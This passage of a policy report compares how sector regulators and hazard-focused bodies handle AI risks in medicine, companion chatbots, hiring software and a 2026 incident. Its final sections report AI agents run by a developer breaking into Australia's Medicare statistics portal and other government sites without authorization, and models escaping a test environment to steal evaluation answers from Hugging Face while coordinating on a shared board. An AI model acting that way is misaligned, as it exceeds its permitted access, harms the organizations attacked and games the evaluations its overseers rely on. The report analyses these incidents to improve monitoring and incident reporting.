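2. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through the first 100 without any. A first stage with no serious mistakes is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 3%, and 500 patients without one would be similar evidence that it is below 0.6%. A rate below 0.6% is reassuring for a skin cream, but would be much less so for a drug that can kill.

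The calculation works because every patient has the same kind of problem and a physician can recognize a wrong prescription. It would not work for someone reading a general chatbot's first 500 conversations, because the next one might be about a different kind of problem, such as chest pain or a divorce.

Utah's first prescribing pilot was more contentious. In January the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) and the state's licensing division made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written, for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The doctors on the state's medical board were not party to the agreement, and they complained in an April letter that they had learned of it only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper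 Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued the day after the letter, acknowledged that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed it. The program was still running in October and covered nearly 200 common medications. By then, Utah had also approved pilots for further refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). An AI office in a commerce department had put a medical use of AI into practice before consulting the people who discipline doctors, and a central AI body could easily make the same mistake in other sectors.

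### Studies of medical and crisis advice

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomized trial, first published in 2025, with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, tried to name the condition, and decided what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

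When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. Participants often gave the models incomplete information and did not always pick the right suggestion from the answers. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the gap of about 60 percentage points strongly supports critics of model testing, because the medical knowledge was in the models and participants still didn't benefit from it.

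In August 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and colleagues published a test of how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions by how dangerous a direct answer could be. The researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times, for a total of 9,000 responses. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. Between these extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish one level of risk from another.

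A central institute could cheaply repeat this test on every new model. But each question was a single message, while a person in trouble may talk to a chatbot every night for months. That same month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

In a trial with 2,302 people, researchers at Britain's AISI had some participants discuss their health, careers or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who did, 75% later reported following its advice. The advice rarely broke safety guidelines, and it had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the control group. The study shows that an AI institute can measure a chatbot's influence on ordinary users. But it followed participants for only two to three weeks and recruited from the general public, so it reveals little about people in crisis or people who depend on a chatbot. CAISI's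 mandate does not mention emotional reliance.

### Companion chatbots, lawsuits and the first laws

A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell products for this purpose, but general-purpose chatbots can also serve it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this came to roughly 1.2 million people a week. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused their distress, since many people who were already suicidal would also turn to it.

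Families have brought the best-known cases to public attention. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its characters. The company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Both complaints give only the family's account, and the settlement does not establish what caused the death of Garcia's son.

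On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their chatbots (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). It asked how the companies evaluated the safety of chatbots acting as companions, and how they limited harm to children and teenagers. Such orders let the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of the effects on children's mental health.

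A month later, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, defined a companion chatbot by what it can do. The law covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The law could therefore cover a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users even if its maker advertises it for office work, whereas the maker's purpose would matter much more under FDA's test.

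Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. Epstein Becker Green points out that the law does not specify how an operator should find out a user's age. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

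From July 2027 operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of times they referred users to crisis services. This number will be hard to interpret, because if one service makes 10,000 referrals and another makes 1,000, the first may have more users in distress or may be better at noticing them. The number of people in crisis each chatbot failed to refer would be more useful, but the law doesn't require operators to report it. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not.

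New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis referrals but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Illinois, one of several states responding to the use of AI in mental health (Covington, 2025), banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. In Congress, senators from both parties introduced a bill in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors. That December, President Trump authorized the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, so the future of some state laws is uncertain.

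### Who found the risk, who heard and who could act

In the Mythos case, a developer and an AI institute found the danger before criminals had the model. With companion chatbots, much of the public evidence came from families after a death. The companies were best placed to find the risk earlier because they had users' conversations. OpenAI's 0.15% figure came from its own data, and no outside researcher could have produced it.

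The findings reached public bodies unevenly. FDA's advisers heard about dangerous responses from general-purpose chatbots at a meeting on a different topic. The FTC could demand information directly from the companies. California's suicide prevention office will get its first reports almost two years after the law requiring them passed.

Developers, courts and federal agencies could all act. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The developer could therefore improve the model's behavior quickly once it made this a priority. Courts can award damages, and the FTC can bring cases. FDA has the most relevant medical expertise but has mostly stayed away from general chatbots.

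### Could a hazard body add "psychological harm" to its list?

A body organized by hazard type could add some relevant tests without much difficulty, such as how a model responds to suicidal users, whether it agrees with delusions, and whether it claims to be a licensed therapist. One finding could help users of general chatbots, companion services and wellness apps, without a health regulator first having to decide whether any of these products is a medical device.

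Dependence is harder to test because it builds up over months and depends on features that a company adds to the model, such as a memory of earlier conversations or a character who says she misses the user. Testers would have to examine finished products and follow real people. They would also have to separate harm from benefit, and a score on a set of questions can't show whether a chatbot that a lonely man talks to every evening is isolating him further or helping him through a bad year.

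"Psychological harm" is also too broad to be one item on a list. Dangerous advice to a suicidal user, romantic attachment and ordinary overuse need different tests. The EU's category of harmful manipulation covers the use of a model to deceive people, but it fits poorly when a user becomes dependent without anyone intending it. An institute would do better to begin with crisis responses, where clinicians largely agree on which answers are worst, and to leave long-term dependence to researchers with the time and clinical staff to study it. Even then, AISI could only publish its results or ask the developer for a fix.

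### Does consumer protection law already cover it?

Consumer protection law has one clear advantage over FDA's rules, because it applies to a company whatever its product is for. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A chatbot that poses as a licensed therapist is clearly deceptive. A service that keeps a child talking after the child repeatedly shows signs of suicidal thinking might well be unfair.

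Existing law covers much of the harm in principle, but it is less useful for finding that harm and depends on others to produce the evidence. The FTC has no duty to test chatbots before release, and its staff are mainly lawyers and economists. To show that a practice is unfair, it needs evidence that the chatbot caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, which is hard to get when the user had other troubles. Private lawsuits have the same problem, and they usually begin after someone has been hurt.

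Taylor Owen, a Canadian scholar of technology policy, argued in testimony to Canada's Parliament that an online harms regulator should handle consumer AI by requiring companies to assess risks and disclose what they find, according to openparliament.ca. He considered systemic risks to health care and finance a separate matter and noted that both fields already had regulators. This arrangement would avoid the argument over whether a chatbot is a medical device and would cover the company that runs the chatbot. But the regulator would need clinicians to judge whether a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager was safe, and it would probably have to borrow them from the health authorities.

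## Hiring software and employment regulators

Employers often let software decide which job applications a person will read. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) reports that more than 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Sector regulators should be well suited to overseeing this software, because employment law already forbids discrimination and the harm comes from a decision that an official can examine.

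### How New York City's audit works

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for hiring or promotion. The rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) narrow the audit requirement to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. The same tool may therefore need an audit at one employer but not at another that gives its score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight.

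An independent auditor must examine the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it. The employer then posts a summary of the results and notifies candidates who live in the city.

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides this rate by that of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

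American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, a convention known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could get perfect ratios.

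The employer is responsible for getting the audit, and the vendor that built the tool has no duty to audit it. The city does not approve auditors, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The department enforces the audit and notice requirements but sends discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

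### Few posted audits and little enforcement

In an early study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Outsiders could not tell these cases from violations, so the study could not estimate how many employers were breaking the law.

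The results employers did post were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail that rule. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a poor ratio has good reason to withhold it, because anyone who sues could use it as evidence, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

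In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' postings and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same postings. The city has a technology office that could have supported the department in a hub-and-spoke system, but the department did not consult it about potential violations.

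The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it also had more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. WilmerHale told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement should produce more audits, but an employer could still post a terrible ratio and keep using the tool.

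### The federal retreat and *Mobley v. Workday*

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on employment discrimination, once planned a larger role. In 2023 it warned employers that they could be liable if an AI tool had a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately excluded a protected group, even unintentionally, without a sufficient business reason. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025. That April, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in September the commission told its staff to close their remaining disparate-impact cases.

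The change matters a great deal for software because a model that never sees an applicant's race can still reject one racial group more often, and there may be no biased manager whose intent an investigator could prove. Disparate-impact law remains in force and applicants can still sue, but an applicant normally sees only her own rejection, while the commission can demand an employer's records.

The leading private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him in 2024, before it changed course. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case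 proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that claims under California law could also go ahead.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, and the company argues that each one decides whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them. The hearing on the age group is due on March 9, 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

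No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday's defense depends on whether the alleged bias comes from a shared tool or from each employer's use of it, which is also the issue in choosing between sector and hazard bodies. If the employers' settings determine the outcome, the evidence has to come from each employer separately.

### Colorado's law for several sectors

States have filled part of the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In October, Connecticut barred employers from citing AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

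Colorado's law covers more sectors. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024 but never implemented it. It repealed and replaced the act on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is narrower, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services.

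The Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA (2026) summarized the main duties. Developers must tell the businesses that use their software its purpose, its known limits and the kinds of data used to train it. A business that turns someone down has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes similar duties for a bank that refuses a loan.

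Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 most violators get 60 days to fix a problem first. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this promise does not bind the office later.

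One office covers employers, landlords and banks, so it could notice the same tool in complaints from all three sectors. But these duties mainly concern explanation and review, and a person who rechecks one rejected application will not see that 500 others failed for the same reason.

### Ten screeners or ten copies of one

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same plant.

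A qualified applicant might apply to ten employers whose screening tools each wrongly reject 20% of qualified people. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the employers all use the same tool and it always judges her the same way, the chance is 20%. Among 100,000 such applicants, the shared tool would shut out about 20,000 from all ten employers, while independent tools would probably shut out nobody.

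Each employer wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in both cases. An inspector who recorded the error rates of all ten employers would write the same report either way.

### How similar the errors are

Real tools fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time if each question had three equally likely wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them. Employers that buy from different suppliers may therefore reject the same people.

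Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4 million real applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, using records from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models used the results to recommend them or not. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

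For comparison, the researchers reanalyzed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. These companies probably used a mix of human screening and tools from different vendors. The share of applicants rejected by every company was about what would be expected by chance, which suggests that shared software caused at least some of the extra rejections at pymetrics.

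The same data showed that auditors can miss disparities in individual positions when they calculate impact ratios across all positions combined. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6% of them had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants.

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
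|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse worker | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both combined | 200 of 400 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |

New York's official example of an audit pools several employers' data in this way. Although pooling exposed a fault in the sector-by-hazard grid, it hides one here because a good result for one job cancels a bad result for another. The totals also don't show whether the same people fail with every employer, so a regulator needs records that follow each applicant across employers.

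The pymetrics study could not show whether the people whom every employer rejected would have been good at the jobs, so the models may have been right to reject some of them.

### A résumé audit of ten language models

Some audits of language models that screen résumés have found bias against women, while others have found the reverse. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models from different developers. They gave each model a job vacancy and two candidates and asked which candidate to call for an interview. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, without changing the qualifications. Each model made 121,600 decisions across 76 occupations.

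They ran it on two versions of each model: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the finished model, which post-training has taught to follow instructions. They counted a candidate as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models usually picked the other person. The share of excluded candidates rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the finished ones. If the ten models chose independently, the share would be about 1%.

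Most of this increase arose because the finished models were better at matching qualifications to the vacancy, so they agreed more often about who was the stronger candidate. That agreement is not evidence of unfairness. The difference between age groups is more worrying, because the finished models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications. Eight of the ten models became less favorable to older candidates after post-training. New York's required audit would miss this bias because it does not cover age.

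The experiment used short profiles instead of full résumés, and models small enough to run on one graphics processor. Employers may use larger models and give them different instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that post-training can spread a bias across developers than it is of how many older people real employers reject.

### Who would notice

An employment regulator that inspected one employer would see, at most, that older applicants did somewhat worse there. Bommasani and colleagues explain that American agencies cannot track people across employers, because the workforce reports they collect contain only anonymous totals. The agencies can also act only on discrimination based on protected traits such as race, sex and age. If a model rejected everyone whose résumé had an unusual layout, the same people could be rejected by every employer that used it without anyone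 breaking discrimination law.

A credit or housing regulator might see the same model misjudge older borrowers or tenants, but would have no particular reason to ask an employment regulator about it. The bodies with access to models mostly do not look for such errors, since AISI, CAISI and the EU's code of practice all focus on other risks.

The vendors are best placed to notice, since they hold results for the same people at many employers. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to use their investigative powers to get this data, and legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. Their own study was possible because pymetrics volunteered its records, and they worry that the findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

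### Judging the job and testing the model

Supporters of sector regulation argue that nobody can judge discrimination without knowing the job. A strength test that rejects more women than men may be reasonable for firefighters but indefensible for clerks. Under federal law, a low impact ratio is a reason to investigate, but an employer can defend the test by showing that the job requires it. The pymetrics results support this argument. The vendor's models had an adverse impact on Black applicants for some positions but not others, so a single score for the vendor would have been misleading.

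This is a strong argument about who should decide whether a disparity is lawful, but a weaker one against testing models centrally, because some causes of a disparity can be measured before any employer uses the model. Bone and colleagues examined intermediate versions of the model Olmo that its developer had published. They traced the increase in age bias to supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns from example answers. Neither an employer that rents a closed model nor the auditor it hires can make this comparison.

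Olmo's developer can correct the bias, but would have to find out which fine-tuning examples led the model to prefer younger people. The developer could not simply skip fine-tuning, because that stage also produced the largest improvement in the model's ability to choose the better-qualified candidate.

Bone and colleagues want central regulators to have standardized audits that measure how closely different firms' hiring biases match. Under a hub-and-spoke design, employment regulators could use the results to choose which vendors and employers to investigate. The audits would need little computing, since the final run of the ten-model experiment took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

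## The 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an AI agent

On June 19, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running for internal training and evaluation broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website belongs to Services Australia, the government agency that administers Medicare. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. The Australian government learned of the breach from an email in September.

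No Australian organization had bought or installed the agent, so a sector regulator had no user to supervise. With a biased hiring tool, an official can question the employer that uses it. The hazard was loss of control at an American developer, and the harm fell on an Australian public agency.

### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduced the company's explanation that the agent had trouble finding the statistics and took unauthorized steps. OpenAI did not intend to release the model, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public products.

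Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Parliament in November. Early on the morning of the breach, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, then turned to the Medicare site.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents retrieved material from New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI decided the episode at the national statistics agency did not meet its own criterion for disclosure. They add that over the summer OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, and copied public data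 from the Securities and Exchange Commission without their trainers' permission.

Public bodies for health, crime, education and finance each had one or two incidents, some of them trivial, and only OpenAI could connect them. This pattern resembles the loss-of-control column in the invented grid.

### Where 92 days went

The prime minister's office heard about the Medicare breach 92 days after it happened. The tabled documents allow a rough division of the delay.

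| Period | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | Services Australia had the email, but the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute had not heard |

The first figure is a maximum, since OpenAI's security team may have noticed the breach shortly before August 12. The team was searching records of billions of old training and evaluation runs.

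OpenAI said it waited in August to give the government a full account. The account it emailed on September 10 was still wrong on an important point. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but OpenAI's public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A short warning in August, with corrections later, would have been more useful. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

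The email went to an inbox where the public can report security weaknesses. Staff found it about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, began checking the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. That pace was reasonable for an ordinary tip-off, but it left the people responsible for national cyber emergencies uninformed. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) had already reported that auditors rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective".

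Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologized to a parliamentary committee.

### Who had a claim to know

Several organizations had good reasons to want the information in June, but hardly any had a right to it.

| Organization | Why it mattered to them | Duty or entitlement at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It ran the agent | No US law required disclosure, and Australia had no compulsory AI incident reporting |
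| US authorities | The developer is American | No right to a report under federal law |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | It evaluates AI models | No compulsory reports from developers |
| Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber agency | It helps defend government systems | Reports from the agencies attacked |
| Privacy regulator | It protects personal information | Notice of breaches of personal information likely to cause serious harm |
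| Health department | It is responsible for Medicare policy | No compulsory AI incident reports, so it depended on Services Australia |

Fortune (2026) reported that after the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, two members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of the members said the company refused to answer.

The privacy regulator was probably not entitled to a report, because the agent had apparently not reached personal records. A privacy law can work as intended without requiring a report when an AI system breaks into a government computer.

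The cyber agency had a working channel for reporting incidents. Government bodies accounted for 31% of the cyber incidents reported to it in 2022–23, according to the national audit office, ANAO. But victims can report only what they notice, and Services Australia apparently had not noticed the intrusion, since its staff had to check whether the weakness described in OpenAI's email was real.

Cybersecurity laws usually require the organization under attack to report it, as the American law of 2022 does. When an agent escapes from a developer, the developer has the logs and is likely to know first. A rule that required only victims to report would not have produced a report about the Medicare portal before September.

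### Hugging Face in July

The Hugging Face breach became public much faster because the victim noticed it. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to an evaluation they were taking. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe findings that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board to try to cheat on the evaluation and that about 700 took part in the attack. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity in late May. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company failed to act on several such signs.

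The first signs appeared in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare breach. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its agents stored copies of web pages instead. If it had done this in late May, the agent could not have reached the Medicare site.

The Hugging Face breach also led OpenAI to search its older runs, where it found the Australian incidents. Australia therefore got its warning partly because a company in another industry had detected and publicly disclosed an attack on itself.

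The European Union was better prepared on paper, with an AI Office and a law requiring developers to report serious incidents. Yet it learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, as the legislator Brando Benifei complained. This may be partly because the Office did not gain its enforcement powers until August 2.

The wording of the duty is another weakness. Fortune reported that developers must tell the AI Office about serious incidents within 15 days, and about the worst within two. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, found that the code of practice OpenAI signed set no deadline for reporting events such as its agents' hijacking of a German wiki. If a law defines incidents by the damage they cause, an agent's escape may not count if it hurts no one, even though the next escape could be much worse.

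The European Commission received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Constantin's article appeared on September 5. By then, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks, but Australia still had not heard about it.

### A deadline or a different division of bodies?

If Australia had directed all AI incident reports to its AI Safety Institute without requiring anyone to report, OpenAI would probably still have written on September 10. Specialists might have recognized the email's importance that day and alerted the prime minister's office, which would have saved at most nine of the 92 days.

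A reporting deadline could have saved more time. If OpenAI had faced a 15-day limit from August 12, its report would have arrived by August 27, 14 days earlier than it did. With a two-day limit, it would have arrived 27 days earlier. So for this incident, a duty to report matters more than whether the report goes to a sector regulator or a hazard body.

Neither change would have shortened the first 54 days, because a reporting deadline usually starts when a company learns of an incident. A company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it chose to search. A useful law would also require developers to monitor their agents during training, when customers are not yet involved and sector regulators have no reason to watch.

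OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff to review it urgently. An outside evaluator with access could test this by running harmless simulated escapes and measuring how long the company takes to notice. An institute that studies loss of control would be well suited to run these tests, which a health regulator could not easily do. How evaluation bodies are divided therefore matters for detection, though it would have made little difference to how quickly OpenAI's email moved through the government.

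The nine days in Canberra also matter more than their small share of the delay suggests, because central officials cannot tell other departments to check their systems until they know about an incident. At the end of September the government ordered departments to urgently review outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). A nine-day delay could allow serious harm if an agent were faster or more destructive.

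The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

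Australia already assigns responsibility for crises by type of hazard, and it treated this breach as a cyber incident. Cyber staff had a weakness to fix, but it was less clear whose job it was to find out why an agent researching skin medicines had broken into a government server, because the incident fell between two types of hazard. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wants technical agencies to share information sooner with the national cyber coordinator.

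A duty to report should also specify who receives the report. OpenAI could have called the Australian cyber agency, but no law specified whom to contact. A single office that is always open and forwards each report to both the attacked organization and the AI specialists would solve most of this problem. It could be part of a cyber agency or an AI institute.

### What Australia proposed afterwards

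In July, before the government knew about the breach, it announced an Office of AI and national AI standards. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) described promises to artists and rules for data centers. A week later, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reported the government's AI safety priorities, which also included privacy and workplace safety. The standards and priorities mostly concern how people and businesses use AI, whereas the Medicare breach happened during a developer's own training and evaluation.

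The November 10 plans are much closer to organization by hazard. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new AI safety regulator could penalize companies that breach security duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents to the government quickly. The AI Safety Institute, in the industry department, would assess the models. Australia would thus keep testing and enforcement in separate bodies, as Britain does, but its institute could give its findings to a regulator with power over developers.

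The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but under the one on compulsory reporting it need only "consider" a duty to report within a set time. That duty would cover misaligned behavior as well as cyber incidents, so a report could be required even when an agent had caused no damage.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists six possible duties for AI companies, including managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation and notifying the Australian government of incidents. None would require a company to notify an organization attacked by an AI agent. This omission made no difference to Services Australia, which is part of the government, but a private hospital would depend on officials to pass on the warning.

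Two of the recommendations could also work against each other. One is to explore legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. The other is to consider a criminal offence for a company whose model causes harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm." The computer scientist Toby Walsh supports criminal liability because he thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. But a company that fears prosecution may search its old records less thoroughly than OpenAI did. Parliament could reduce this risk by counting good monitoring and prompt reporting as reasonable steps and punishing concealment more heavily than the original failure.

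Australia also has limited leverage over developers based abroad. The review recommends encouraging them to open research and safety operations there and exploring staff exchanges with them. These measures might give officials earlier and better information, but they also give the government a reason to avoid offending the companies it wants to attract.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified people to test models and investigate incidents. Hiring them from Services Australia or the cyber agency would staff the new regulator fastest, but it would risk a loss of expertise like the one before HIH collapsed.

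## Standards bodies: general standards and their sector versions

Standards bodies have long combined the two structures by writing one general standard and then a version for each industry. A technical standard is a document in which experts set out an agreed way of doing something, such as designing an emergency stop. Most standards bodies are private and cannot punish a company that ignores a standard, but a law or a large customer can make it hard to avoid.

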